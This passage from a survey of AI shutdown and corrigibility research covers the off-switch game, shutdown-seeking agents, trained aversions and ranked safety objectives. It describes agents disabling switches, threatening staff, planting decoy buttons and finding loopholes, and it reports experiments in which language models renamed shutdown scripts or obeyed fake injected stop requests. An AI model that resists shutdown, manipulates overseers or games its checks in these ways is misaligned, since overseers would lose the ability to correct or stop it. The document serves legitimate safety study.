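For their own analysis of mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove both assumptions. They allow any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers. These are the chance that the plan is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly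 in each case. (One line of their main theorem contains the wrong probability, but the proof has the right one.) It follows that the robot prefers going ahead to asking when:

P(good) × average gain × chance of a mistaken stop > P(bad) × average loss × chance of a correct stop

A fact-finder that is 80% sure its plan is good compares 8 times the chance that staff block a good plan with 2 times the chance that they block a bad one. If the staff catch every bad plan but also block more than a quarter of the good ones, the agent disables its switch. If they never block a good plan, it has no reason to disable the switch, however many bad plans they miss. In this model, an agent is more likely to bypass staff who block good plans than staff who miss bad ones, which is the reverse of what most safety engineers would want.

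Even a very low error rate in a person's answers can make it better for an AI to act without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) describes Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The limit is this low because a mistaken "no" loses 45 on average, while a mistaken "yes" loses only 5. Alice's answer might mislead Rob because of a bad phone line, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

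People can also decide badly because they know less than the AI. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that people know everything the AI knows and finds that giving people more information can sometimes make the AI defer to them less.

Designers could respond by making the agent less confident than its evidence warrants, but it would then make worse choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows faster when the agent has more actions to choose from.

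### Listening without obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. In the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides. Neth points out that deferring requires more than this, because an agent that defers also gives up the option of ignoring the answer.

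Suppose Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time. Rob has no objection to listening to her, but if he could then do as he liked, he would book the hotel even after a "no", because the booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average.

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that real agents will have this certainty, since updating perfectly is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction. In some situations, an agent with any doubt about its updating will do better to refuse free information. So will some agents that don't maximise expected utility, including the risk-weighted agents discussed earlier.

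Unusual attitudes to risk don't always make an agent less willing to defer. If the person never errs, leaving the switch alone does at least as well whether the plan is good or bad, so a risk-weighted agent would defer too. If the person can err and the agent is 80% sure the plan is good, an expected utility maximiser defers up to an error rate of 20%. A cautious agent with r(p) = p² defers up to about 24%, and a risk-loving agent with r(p) = 2p − p² only up to about 10%.

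Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the robot in their game can learn about the person only through the off switch. Suppose the fact-finder thinks its plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and the staff err 10% of the time. It would expect 4 from leaving the switch alone. If it could disable the switch, read the staff's old emails and work out what they want with 95% accuracy, it would expect 4.5. Reading the emails before disabling the switch would only delay the problem. If the emails suggested that the plan was good, the agent would be 95% sure of it and would no longer defer to staff who are wrong 10% of the time.

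If the agent's estimates are right, the staff also do better when it disobeys. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows instructions. But the agent's estimates may be wrong, and people may find this out only after it has stopped obeying them.

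### When the agent learns the wrong lesson

Soares and colleagues raised this objection in 2015, before the off-switch game existed. They said that an agent uncertain about its utility function might accept some changes to its preferences but would still resist correction of the rule it uses to settle the uncertainty. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, expecting to be able to complain if it does something alarming. The agent sets out to learn whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, but it would still resist the programmers' attempts to stop it drugging people by switching it off. The objection drops the assumption that the designers have correctly specified what the agent is uncertain about.

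Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* makes this objection precise. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which would make the machine value the risky action at 2 or 54.

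The faulty machine is uncertain, as the theory requires, but it considers the risky action better in either case. If the person orders it to shut down, it can only treat the order as a mistake. A sign error coincides with a harmful action 5% of the time, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no other case is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

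Forcing the machine to obey shutdown orders solves this version of the problem. The person can order the safe action and then shut down any machine that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid situations where people are able to shut it down, it will, and the average becomes negative again. Carey concludes that people need a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the design contains large errors. Carey also concludes that the machine must have no incentive to remove this module, but meeting that requirement means solving the shutdown problem again.

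Making an agent uncertain about what people want was meant to spare designers from specifying it exactly. Neth argues that once people can send misleading signals, designers must instead get the agent's initial probabilities right, which is presumably just as hard. In his example, adapted from Russell, an agent is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the agent even slightly doubts that people will tell it what they really want, it may go ahead without asking.

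Researchers have made progress in building such agents. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, which learned to help people in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a game, the designers can make sure that the person's real goal is among the possibilities, but nobody knows how to guarantee this for everything people care about.

### Requests before a catastrophe

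Thorstad uses deference for a narrower purpose. He addresses the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival because people couldn't switch off a malfunctioning system. This argument needs only what he calls the catastrophic shutdown problem. When an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, it should shut down on request and not try to prevent the request. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. Thorstad argues that the First Theorem doesn't show that this problem is difficult.

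He objects that Thornley's model leaves out requests, so he adds them and calls the result an enriched shutdown-influencing state. He starts with how a request changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose a plan is worth 10 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −1,000. Carrying on has an expected value of 8.99, so the agent wants to continue. Suppose people would ask it to stop 90% of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 1% of the time otherwise. After a request, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 8% and the expected value of carrying on falls to about −73, so the agent would rather shut down. Unlike in the off-switch game, the agent has this evidence before it chooses, so the First Theorem can apply, this time in people's favour.

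A request also changes the histories the agent compares. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but once told to drop it, he would rather drop it. Similarly, an agent that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent between a life in which it was asked to stop and complied, and an otherwise identical life in which it resisted. This violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the theorem no longer applies.

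### How much the agent has to care

Thornley could reply that both parts of this argument assume an agent that already cares enough about what people want. In the example above, the request changes the agent's mind only if the agent values the catastrophe below about −111. If it values the catastrophe at −50, carrying on is still worth about 5 after the request. An agent that cares only about discovering facts, and expects to go on discovering them after the catastrophe, would learn from the request mainly that somebody is about to press the button, which gives it a reason to lock the door quickly.

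Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks that claiming they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning goes much further. His dog often disobeys him, but "he will not eat me". He says that anyone who expects agents to be that confused or unconcerned needs to argue for it.

Thorstad is right about what the theorem proves. It takes the agent's preferences as given, so it can't show what an agent would prefer after a serious warning. Even an agent with no concern for people might want to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy its laboratory.

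But Thornley's reply is stronger as a guide to design, because a shutdown button matters most for agents that realise they are about to cause a catastrophe and don't mind. A warning could stop an agent that doesn't realise what it is about to do, but it gives agents that don't mind no reason to stop. Such agents are also more common among those about to cause a catastrophe than among agents in general.

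The catastrophic version also leaves out most occasions when people would want to use the button. If the staff ask the fact-finder to stop because it has been reading medical records, the harm is real but limited, and the agent may think they are being too cautious. An agent that cares enough about people to avoid killing everyone might not care enough to stop for this. To rely on deference here, designers would need to know how heavily the agent weighs people's wishes against its other goals, including in situations that never came up in training. They currently can't verify this any better than they can verify a trained dislike of tampering.

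## Agents whose goal is to be shut down

Deference protects the shutdown button only if the agent cares enough about what people want. An agent might also let people press the button because it wants to be shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) proposes building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from such an agent by blocking its access to the button until it had done what they asked.

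Goldstein and Robinson call this "beneficial goal misalignment". Shutdown is easy to define and achieve, unlike the human goals that designers usually try to give an AI. There would normally be no point in building an agent that wanted nothing else, but the barriers make useful work its easiest way to get shut down.

Suppose the staff lock the fact-finder's button in a safe and promise to open the safe once the agent has discovered ten facts. The agent doesn't care about facts, but it discovers them to get to the button. If it learns to crack the safe's code, it will do that instead and shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a barrier like this for each ability that worries people. For example, the shutdown instructions could be on a website if an AI isn't supposed to go online, or the button could be outside a room that a robot isn't supposed to leave. Ideally, each barrier stops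 the agent until it develops the dangerous ability, then fails immediately.

### The requirement it gives up

The theorems predict that this agent will try to cause its own shutdown. Theorem 2 from 2015 implies that an agent will do so if the payoff for shutdown is high enough, and this agent values nothing else. The second clause of the First Theorem implies that an agent that prefers the button to be pressed will reliably choose Cause. Under the second clause of the Third Theorem, a patient agent may also give something up to cause the shutdown.

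Goldstein and Robinson accept this. They give up the requirement that an agent must not cause the shutdown button to be pressed. That requirement is on both the 2015 and 2024 lists, so their design doesn't solve the shutdown problem as defined by either list, but they argue that it can still be safe.

The prediction doesn't follow if the fact-finder wants to be shut down at some point, doesn't care when, and is certain that the staff will keep their promise. It then has no preference between a press tonight and a press next week, so it has no reason under the First Theorem to cause one tonight. But a real agent would have some doubt about the promise, so by Better Chances it would prefer any action that made its eventual shutdown more likely.

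Giving up the requirement means designers no longer need to set the payoff precisely. In the 2015 model, the safe range moved whenever the agent's prospects changed. A shutdown-seeking agent needs only a payoff above the upper threshold, so designers can choose a very large one. Goldstein and Robinson similarly think it would be considerably harder to train an AI to have the exact weighting that utility indifference requires than to reward it for shutting down.

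### A goal that is easy to specify

The first of three claimed benefits of making shutdown an agent's goal is that designers could specify the goal and train for it. They could define shutdown as the agent's use of computing power falling below some threshold, and train the agent by rewarding it whenever it pressed a shutdown button. They could also use the same goal for every job, whether the agent runs a business or writes code, and change only the barriers between the agent and shutdown.

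Training could still give the agent the wrong goal. The agent might learn to care about pressing the button rather than about shutting down, and then it would have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Or it might learn to shut down as many times as possible, which would give it a reason to get itself restarted.

Goldstein and Robinson suggest that designers might avoid the first mistake by building the goal into the rewards, an idea they take from Martin, Everitt and Hutter's *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). That paper studies AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, but whose own calculations no computer could carry out. At each step, AIXI assigns probabilities to what it might perceive next, and these can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing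 probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it never perceives or does anything again. They prove that an agent maximising its reward treats death the same as a state where the reward is 0 forever.

Whether such an agent seeks death depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. If staying alive earns 0.3 per step and death earns 0, the agent avoids death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive earns −0.7 but death still earns 0, so the agent seeks death. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that already knows how its environment works.

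An agent behaves less predictably if it has to learn which actions lead to shutdown. AIXI could only learn from experience that its surroundings are deadly by dying, after which it can't learn anything. So the longer it survives, the closer its estimate of the risk on its current path gets to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that actions it has never tried would kill it. If a death-seeking agent learned in this way, a long period of ordinary work could convince it that ordinary work doesn't lead to shutdown, which would give it a reason to try something else.

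### Less reason to gather power

The second claimed benefit concerns what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. Like the fact-finder with a target of three facts, an agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips can always become slightly surer of success by making more or recounting them. If it does this for long enough, it ends up competing with people for resources.

An agent that has shut down can't keep checking that it has. It is also hard for an agent to be wrong about this, because an agent that is thinking can tell that it is still running. Any entrenchment would therefore have to happen before it shuts down. For example, an agent might fear that people would stop it from ever trying again if its first attempt failed, and decide to disempower them first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that trying to disempower people would probably make them try to stop the agent, so simply trying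 to shut down would be more likely to succeed. People who noticed its plan could also let it shut down.

This reply works less well if the agent wants to stay off forever. Staff will want to restart a useful fact-finder for the next job, so the agent has a reason to prevent this. It might destroy its own hardware or act against the staff. Goldstein and Robinson worry more about agents that want a temporary shutdown, since these might set up defences to protect themselves while they are off. Designers could try to make the agent care only about ending its current run, but this makes the goal harder to define.

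The agent's behavior also depends on what it counts as itself. If it counts only the program now running, it may leave copies behind. If it counts every copy and every similar system, it may try to destroy them all, and Goldstein and Robinson mention the possibility that it would destroy the world to be sure.

### A tripwire that the agent wants to trigger

The third claimed benefit is that the agent would shut down when it became dangerous, without anyone having to monitor it. If the fact-finder learned to hack, it would hack the safe first. The staff would find it switched off and know it had gained an ability they hadn't planned for.

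A very capable agent might get past every barrier to its own shutdown on its first day and do no work. Goldstein and Robinson think this would be useful to know, because it would show that people weren't yet good enough at designing barriers. In their view, people should also be relieved that the agent had no worse goal.

The tripwire works only if the agent has the shutdown goal. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their proposal does little about an AI that hides a different goal during testing, or one whose goals change later. If the fact-finder never opens the safe, the staff may not be able to tell whether it can't or doesn't want to.

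### Doing harm to get switched off

The main objection is that an agent that wants to be shut down may do harm to make people shut it down. If the fact-finder can't open the safe, for example, it could publish the medical records, and the staff would probably shut it down within the hour. This danger led Soares and colleagues to ban agents from causing their shutdown button to be pressed.

Goldstein and Robinson distinguish the worry that the agent might be unsafe, because of what it does to get people to stop it, from the worry that it might be useless, because people keep having to stop it. They treat both as signs of a badly designed barrier. In their example, an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off. People turn it off and then build a new version that gains less from misbehaving. Goldstein and Robinson say the objection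 would be decisive only if a critic showed that effective barriers are impossible.

A slow shutdown is one way to make misbehaviour less attractive, because the agent would shut down sooner by doing its job. When the agent misbehaves, people cut its computing power until it can barely run, leaving it too weak to manipulate anyone or hasten its shutdown.

Whether this works depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose the fact-finder's job takes seven days, after which it thinks there is a 95% chance that the staff will keep their promise to shut it down. If it publishes the records instead, it thinks there is a 99% chance of being shut down, after one day or, if the staff use a slow shutdown, after fifteen. The agent values being shut down at 1, multiplied by a weight for each day it waits.

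| Weight per day | Finish the job | Publish, fast shutdown | Publish, slow shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | **0.89** | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.95 | **0.99** | **0.99** |

A slow shutdown deters an impatient agent but not a perfectly patient one, which cares only about whether it will eventually be shut down. To deter the patient agent, the staff must be more likely to shut it down after good work than after harmful behaviour. This is difficult because people almost always want to stop an AI that is doing harm and are often tempted to keep a useful one running. The staff could leave an agent that had misbehaved barely running forever, but then they could never finish shutting down the agents they trusted least.

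Threats are a particular problem with shutdown-seeking agents. If an ordinary agent threatened to publish the records unless the staff bought it a bigger laboratory, they would try to shut it down. It doesn't want that, so it has a reason not to make the threat. A shutdown-seeking agent isn't deterred in this way, because shutdown is what it is demanding. Its threats are also easier to give in to, because the staff can be fairly confident that it won't carry them out once it is off. And since it cares only about being shut down, it has no reason to choose a small threat over a large one if the large one is more likely to work.

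People could respond by always shutting down an agent that makes a plausible threat. This would limit the damage and push designers towards better barriers, but it would also make threats an excellent way for the agent to get shut down. People could also create two kinds of shutdown, one that the agent wants and one that it wants to avoid, and use the second as a punishment. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from using the second kind, which recreates the original shutdown problem.

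Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using these agents only during development. People would build shutdown-seeking agents first, use them to check that their methods for building AI were sound, and then build agents with ordinary goals for real work. This avoids much of the safety tax, because the deployed agents wouldn't try to get themselves switched off. But as they point out, the deployed agents wouldn't have the tripwire. They would also need some other solution to the shutdown problem.

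### Successors without the goal

A shutdown-seeking agent might build other agents that don't want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson discuss an agent that people will shut down only after it has made enough paperclips, and that builds specialised agents to help. They expect it to build these carefully because, like human designers, it risks building an agent that learns the wrong goal or pursues the right one in a harmful way. Because shutdown is a safe goal for any task, it might well give the agents it builds that goal too.

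This is plausible only while the first agent still needs its successors to behave. Human designers worry about what their AIs will do next year because they expect to be affected by it, but the fact-finder expects to be off by then. It might write software for its laboratory robots so that they find the ten facts sooner. Its goal is unaffected if the robots keep running after it has shut down and ignore every order to stop. It needs to control them only until the staff open the safe, and a restraint that lasts until then might be much easier to build than a safe goal. If software that ignores the button is even slightly quicker to write, an agent that wants to shut down soon will choose it.

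Goldstein and Robinson note that utility indifference had the same weakness. They also admit that their agent isn't corrigible in the wider sense, because it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. If the staff tried to retrain the fact-finder to care about facts, it might resist because it would expect the retraining to delay or prevent its shutdown.

### Shutdown safety valves

A shutdown goal could also be a safeguard in an agent that has another purpose. In a forum post from May 2023, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, Eric Zhang suggested an AI that ultimately wants to cease to exist and treats the task its programmers set as secondary. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea. The agent's primary goal is to shut down, and if it can't, its secondary goal is to be helpful. An agent about as capable as its designers expected would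 be unable to shut itself down, so it would do its work. One that was much more capable would switch itself off, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

Conitzer puts the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, with the off switch between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Every ability that worries people should provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, if the worry is that the agent will learn to manipulate people, the inner sandbox could open when the agent solves certain puzzles about what people are thinking. The puzzles must be easier than manipulating somebody. If the worry is internet access, a public web page could shut the agent down as soon as it visits.

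The goal needs careful wording. An agent whose only goal is to press the shutdown button might find a way to press it without shutting down, and an agent whose only goal is to shut down might do so by blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the agent's goal is to shut down by pressing the button.

Conitzer also sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume. In simplified form, for every dangerous level of ability:

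1. Some lower level of ability is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
2. People test an AI between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
3. That AI escapes at once and presses the button.
4. People then stop building more capable AIs.

These assumptions imply that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. Conitzer calls them very strong and lists them to show where the difficulties are. The shutdown goal helps only with the third. The first requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability, the second rules out sudden jumps in ability, and the fourth depends on human restraint. A company whose agent keeps switching itself off may strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns stop, which defeats the purpose of the valve.

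The advantage of a backup is that designers can combine it with other safety methods. They can make the secondary goal as harmless as they know how, then add the backup in case they have made a mistake. Conitzer would like to prove that adding it never makes things worse, but says this can't hold in general, because an unexpectedly powerful AI might benefit us if it stayed on.

The valve can also make things worse in a more ordinary way. Suppose the designers have trained the fact-finder to care about the patients whose records it has read. The valve gives an agent that otherwise had no wish to publish those records a primary goal that publishing them would serve, and makes its concern for the patients secondary. Conitzer would say that the inner sandbox was too strong, since an agent that can manipulate people should already have had an easier way out. That may be right for subtle manipulation,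 but publishing stolen records takes no special skill.

Making the shutdown goal less important would help only a little. If shutdown had absolute priority, the agent would keep looking for a way out as long as it had any chance of finding one. Conitzer expects that designers can get the agent to give up soon and work instead. Suppose shutting down is worth as much to the agent as 100 extra days of work. It won't then spend a day on an escape attempt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, because that chance is worth only a tenth of a day's work. But it would spend a minute writing a threatening email with a 5% chance of getting it switched off, because that chance is worth five days' work.

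Conitzer also worries that people could come to depend on a powerful agent that has repeatedly failed to shut itself down, and then one day it succeeds. To avoid this, he suggests puzzles that an agent either solves immediately or never solves. He also warns that agents may not pursue their given goals in a straightforward way. For example, a language model trained to complete every objective might delay shutting down until it had finished its secondary task, and make large changes to the world in the meantime.

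### What the barriers have to do

A shutdown-seeking agent doesn't try to stop people from pressing its button, and designers can get this result without setting a precise payoff or teaching the agent to care about people. The proposal solves this part of the shutdown problem but changes the rest by dropping the ban on causing a press and making the agent's usefulness depend on its surroundings instead of its goal. The barriers must then ensure that, whatever the agent can do, honest work or a harmless escape is an easier way to shut down than doing harm.

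This seems achievable for unusual abilities such as breaking codes, because designers can choose how strong to make the safe. It is much harder for abilities that the job requires. A fact-finder that can write a useful email to the staff can also write a threatening one, and no puzzle or sandbox can block one without blocking the other. The outcome then depends on how people respond. They want a shutdown button to quickly stop an agent that is doing harm, but a quick shutdown would reward this agent for the harm. The proposal is therefore most promising for agents in a closed laboratory, where the worst they can do to get switched off is waste people's time.

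## Agents trained to leave the button alone

A shutdown-seeking agent may do harm to reach its button, so its safety depends on the barriers around it. Designers could instead train the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, or forbid interference outright. The fact-finder would still prefer to stay on and discover more facts, but would leave the door unlocked because it dislikes locking it.

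An agent trained to leave the button alone violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem doesn't apply to it. Theorem 1 from 2015 covers an expected utility maximiser that loses points for interfering, because the penalty is part of its utility. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent could still resist if shutdown were worth little enough to it, but their theorem doesn't show that every penalty is too small. No theorem in the sequence rules out this escape, so its critics have to rely on informal arguments.

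### Strong enough

Suppose the fact-finder will end with 4 facts if somebody presses the button and 10 if nobody does. Locking the door takes no time and cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, so it gains the agent 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 facts on average. If the agent dislikes locking doors as much as losing 3 facts, it won't lock this one. But if it then discovers an archive that would bring its total to 100 if nobody presses the button, locking the door gains it 0.4 × 96 = 38.4 facts on average, and it will lock the door despite the same dislike.

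Thornley worries that an agent's dislike of interfering with the button might be strong enough for everything it meets in training, but too weak to restrain it when it gets a chance to achieve far more than ever before. Nobody can currently measure how strong a neural network's aversions are, so people might learn that one was too weak only when it failed.

Thornley uses the Third Theorem to suggest how large the temptation to interfere could be. In the earlier example, an agent with a weight of 0.9 on the next step would give up about 91 facts now to avoid a shutdown, and he says such an agent might also be willing to overcome an aversion. The theorem shows that a patient agent can gain a lot by interfering, but it doesn't prove that the agent will overcome its dislike of doing so, because an agent that dislikes interfering for its own sake may not meet the theorem's conditions.

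### General enough

The agent's dislike of interfering with the button also has to cover every way of interfering. Soares and colleagues considered adding penalties to the utility function for deceiving people, blocking the button and building agents without buttons. An agent that thinks its programmers might change its goals has a reason to convince them that nothing needs changing. A penalty for deception just gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover.

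They argue that programmers who build a system that looks for ways to harm them have already made a mistake, even if the search is bound to fail. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

That argument works best against penalties that somebody has written down. A trained dislike needn't be so precisely defined, and an agent that had really learned to dislike deceiving people might not look for loopholes. Thornley objects that we couldn't tell whether it had learned this. Suppose trainers give the fact-finder less reward whenever it blocks a person's way to the button, and it eventually stops. It may have learned to dislike interfering in general, or only to dislike blocking people's way, and both would produce the same behaviour in training.

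The trainers could also punish misleading arguments, decoy buttons, and asking another agent to block the button, but the same doubt would remain about any tricks they hadn't thought of. There is no simple formula for what counts as interfering, so the agent is more likely to have learned a list of forbidden tricks.

The Third Theorem supports this argument more than it supports the argument about strength. Its assumptions can still hold if we compare only lives in which the agent does nothing it dislikes. A patient agent might then give something up to look for a trick that its dislike doesn't cover. If the agent gives the next step a weight of 0.9, a 10% chance of finding a trick that saves 101 facts at that step is worth about 9 facts now.

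Thorstad replies that designers need to train this dislike only if their agents would otherwise resist requests to stop and go on to cause catastrophes, which Thornley hasn't shown. By the reasoning in Thorstad's snake example, a model that has learned not to block the button probably won't build a decoy either.

This is a good reason to expect training to help. But Thornley wants assurance, and it is harder for a trained dislike to hold up in an agent that can look for exceptions than to extend to a new kind of snake. He concludes that a trained dislike can be at most part of the solution.

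### Putting the switch before the task

Designers could deal with strength by ranking the agent's objectives, so that no success at its task could make up for interfering. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five, in this order:

1. **Deference:** Propose an action and wait for approval, instead of going ahead without it or shutting down.
2. **Switch access:** Leave the off switch as usable as it would have been if the agent had done nothing.
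3. **Truthfulness:** Say only true things.
4. **Low impact:** Leave a range of other measures, which the designers choose, as they would have been if the agent had done nothing.
5. **Task:** Do the job, whose value has an upper and a lower limit.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these objectives, with weights that keep the lower objectives from outweighing the higher ones. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the smallest possible side effect scores −0.1. Weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for approval scores 1 on deference and going ahead without it scores −1, so going ahead loses the agent 2 × 313 = 626 points. Moving from the worst possible score to the best on truthfulness, impact and the task would gain it 404 + 201 + 20 = 625 points.

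Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, keep the switch usable, tell the truth and minimise its impact. It then does its task as well as those objectives allow. The agent waits however often staff are wrong, whereas an agent in the off-switch game could have reason to bypass staff who block too many good plans.

The ranking answers the worry about strength. The archive can't tempt the fact-finder, because no discovery can be worth more than 10 points.

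It also makes the agent less useful. The fact-finder has to ask before everything it does, and it would give up its whole task to avoid the smallest side effect its designers count. Nayebi suggests that designers could ignore effects below some margin. But the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it could make a long series of small changes that each fall below the margin.

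The second objective penalises any change to how usable the switch is, including improvements. This keeps the agent from spending all its time guarding the switch, but it also penalises the agent for repairing a switch that somebody else has broken. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents to repair their buttons, or at least to report the damage.

### What the ranking assumes

In practice, an agent would probably learn these objectives from data and get them slightly wrong. Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure in a single round is then at most a constant times the total error. This total includes four times the learned score's largest error in any possible situation.

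Suppose the fact-finder's measure of switch access was learned without any examples of decoy buttons. The agent disconnects the real button and leaves a convincing fake on the wall, and the measure still rates the switch as fully usable. The combined score is then wrong by the full weight on switch access. For any weights that meet Nayebi's conditions, an error this large raises the theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure above 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

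The proof therefore assumes the generality that Thornley says nobody can confirm. Nayebi acknowledged in 2025 that the remaining challenge was "data coverage and generalization". His proposed measure of deference in current language models shows how hard this could be. It is the probability that the model outputs a signal to stop, and a model could score well on it while writing the staff a misleading email.

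The proof for agents that act over many rounds has another limit. It requires each of three safety margins to be larger than:

2Mγ/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight on the next step, and M is the sum of the four safety weights and the most the task can contribute. The margin for low impact is always smaller than the weight on low impact, and M is always more than 4.5 times that weight. So γ has to be below 0.1, but an agent needs a γ of about 0.495 to meet even Thornley's low standard of usefulness.

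Nayebi suggested widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but larger weights also raise M, so no choice of weights removes this limit. Even with γ below 0.1, the upper bound on the chance of failure over ten rounds includes a factor of more than a billion. The proof doesn't cover patient agents with these objectives, though they might still behave well.

Nayebi meets the 2015 demand about successors by assuming that every agent inherits the objectives of the agent that created it. He also proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent that has been tampered with, whether it will ever break the rules. People can check an agent's behaviour over a fixed number of steps, but its dislike of interfering with the button may still fail later.

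### Tests on language models

In a maths experiment that Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026, asking for the next problem triggered a shutdown, and how often models resisted depended heavily on their instructions. According to Thorstad, telling the models to allow shutdown cut resistance from 88% or more to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should do so even if it interfered with their task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% only when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

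Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version. The model counted as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning, so even submitting its answers early was a failure.

| What the prompt said about shutdown | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
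| Allowing shutdown comes before all other instructions, and the model should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

Some of the failures in the second row were direct interference. Gemini tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's permission to run. With the instructions in the last two rows, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths.

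The researchers concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions and gave little evidence of a drive to survive. One commenter on their post objected that a model might recognize that avoiding shutdown helps it finish its task but still care more about following explicit instructions. An author replied that this reasoning could be specific to the task and needn't reflect a general tendency towards self-preservation.

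Either explanation is evidence against the idea that current models already have a general disposition not to interfere. A model with that disposition should have left the script alone without a carefully worded prompt. But the test may be a poor guide to what models would do elsewhere, because Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the failures without advance warning and 89% of the failures after the simple warning.

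A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model complies in all 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. That limit applies only to the prompt tested, and small changes in wording affected the results. The clearer prompts written by Schlatter's team worked less well than the DeepMind researchers' own prompts when the DeepMind researchers tried them.

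### Stopping in the middle of real work

In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested a wider range of situations. They inserted a shutdown request partway through records of agents at work and observed what a model did next. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six kinds of request and ten positions for each. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from their trusted operator.

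Most models almost always stopped. The overall failure rate was 0.8% on software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded conversations with software developers.

The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read. In those last tests, stopping was the mistake. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2:

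| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The last column shows a difficulty for training. If trainers taught a model to stop whenever it received a written instruction to, anyone who could get text into its input could switch it off. The model has to learn to stop only for the right people, which is more complicated and so easier to learn wrongly.

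The results also support Thornley's worry about generality, because good behaviour in one setting didn't always carry over to another. Qwen failed to stop 0.9% of the time when fixing bugs but 11.7% on command-line tasks. In the developer conversations it failed 6.1% of the time overall, but 18.2% when the request was a plain instruction to stop now.

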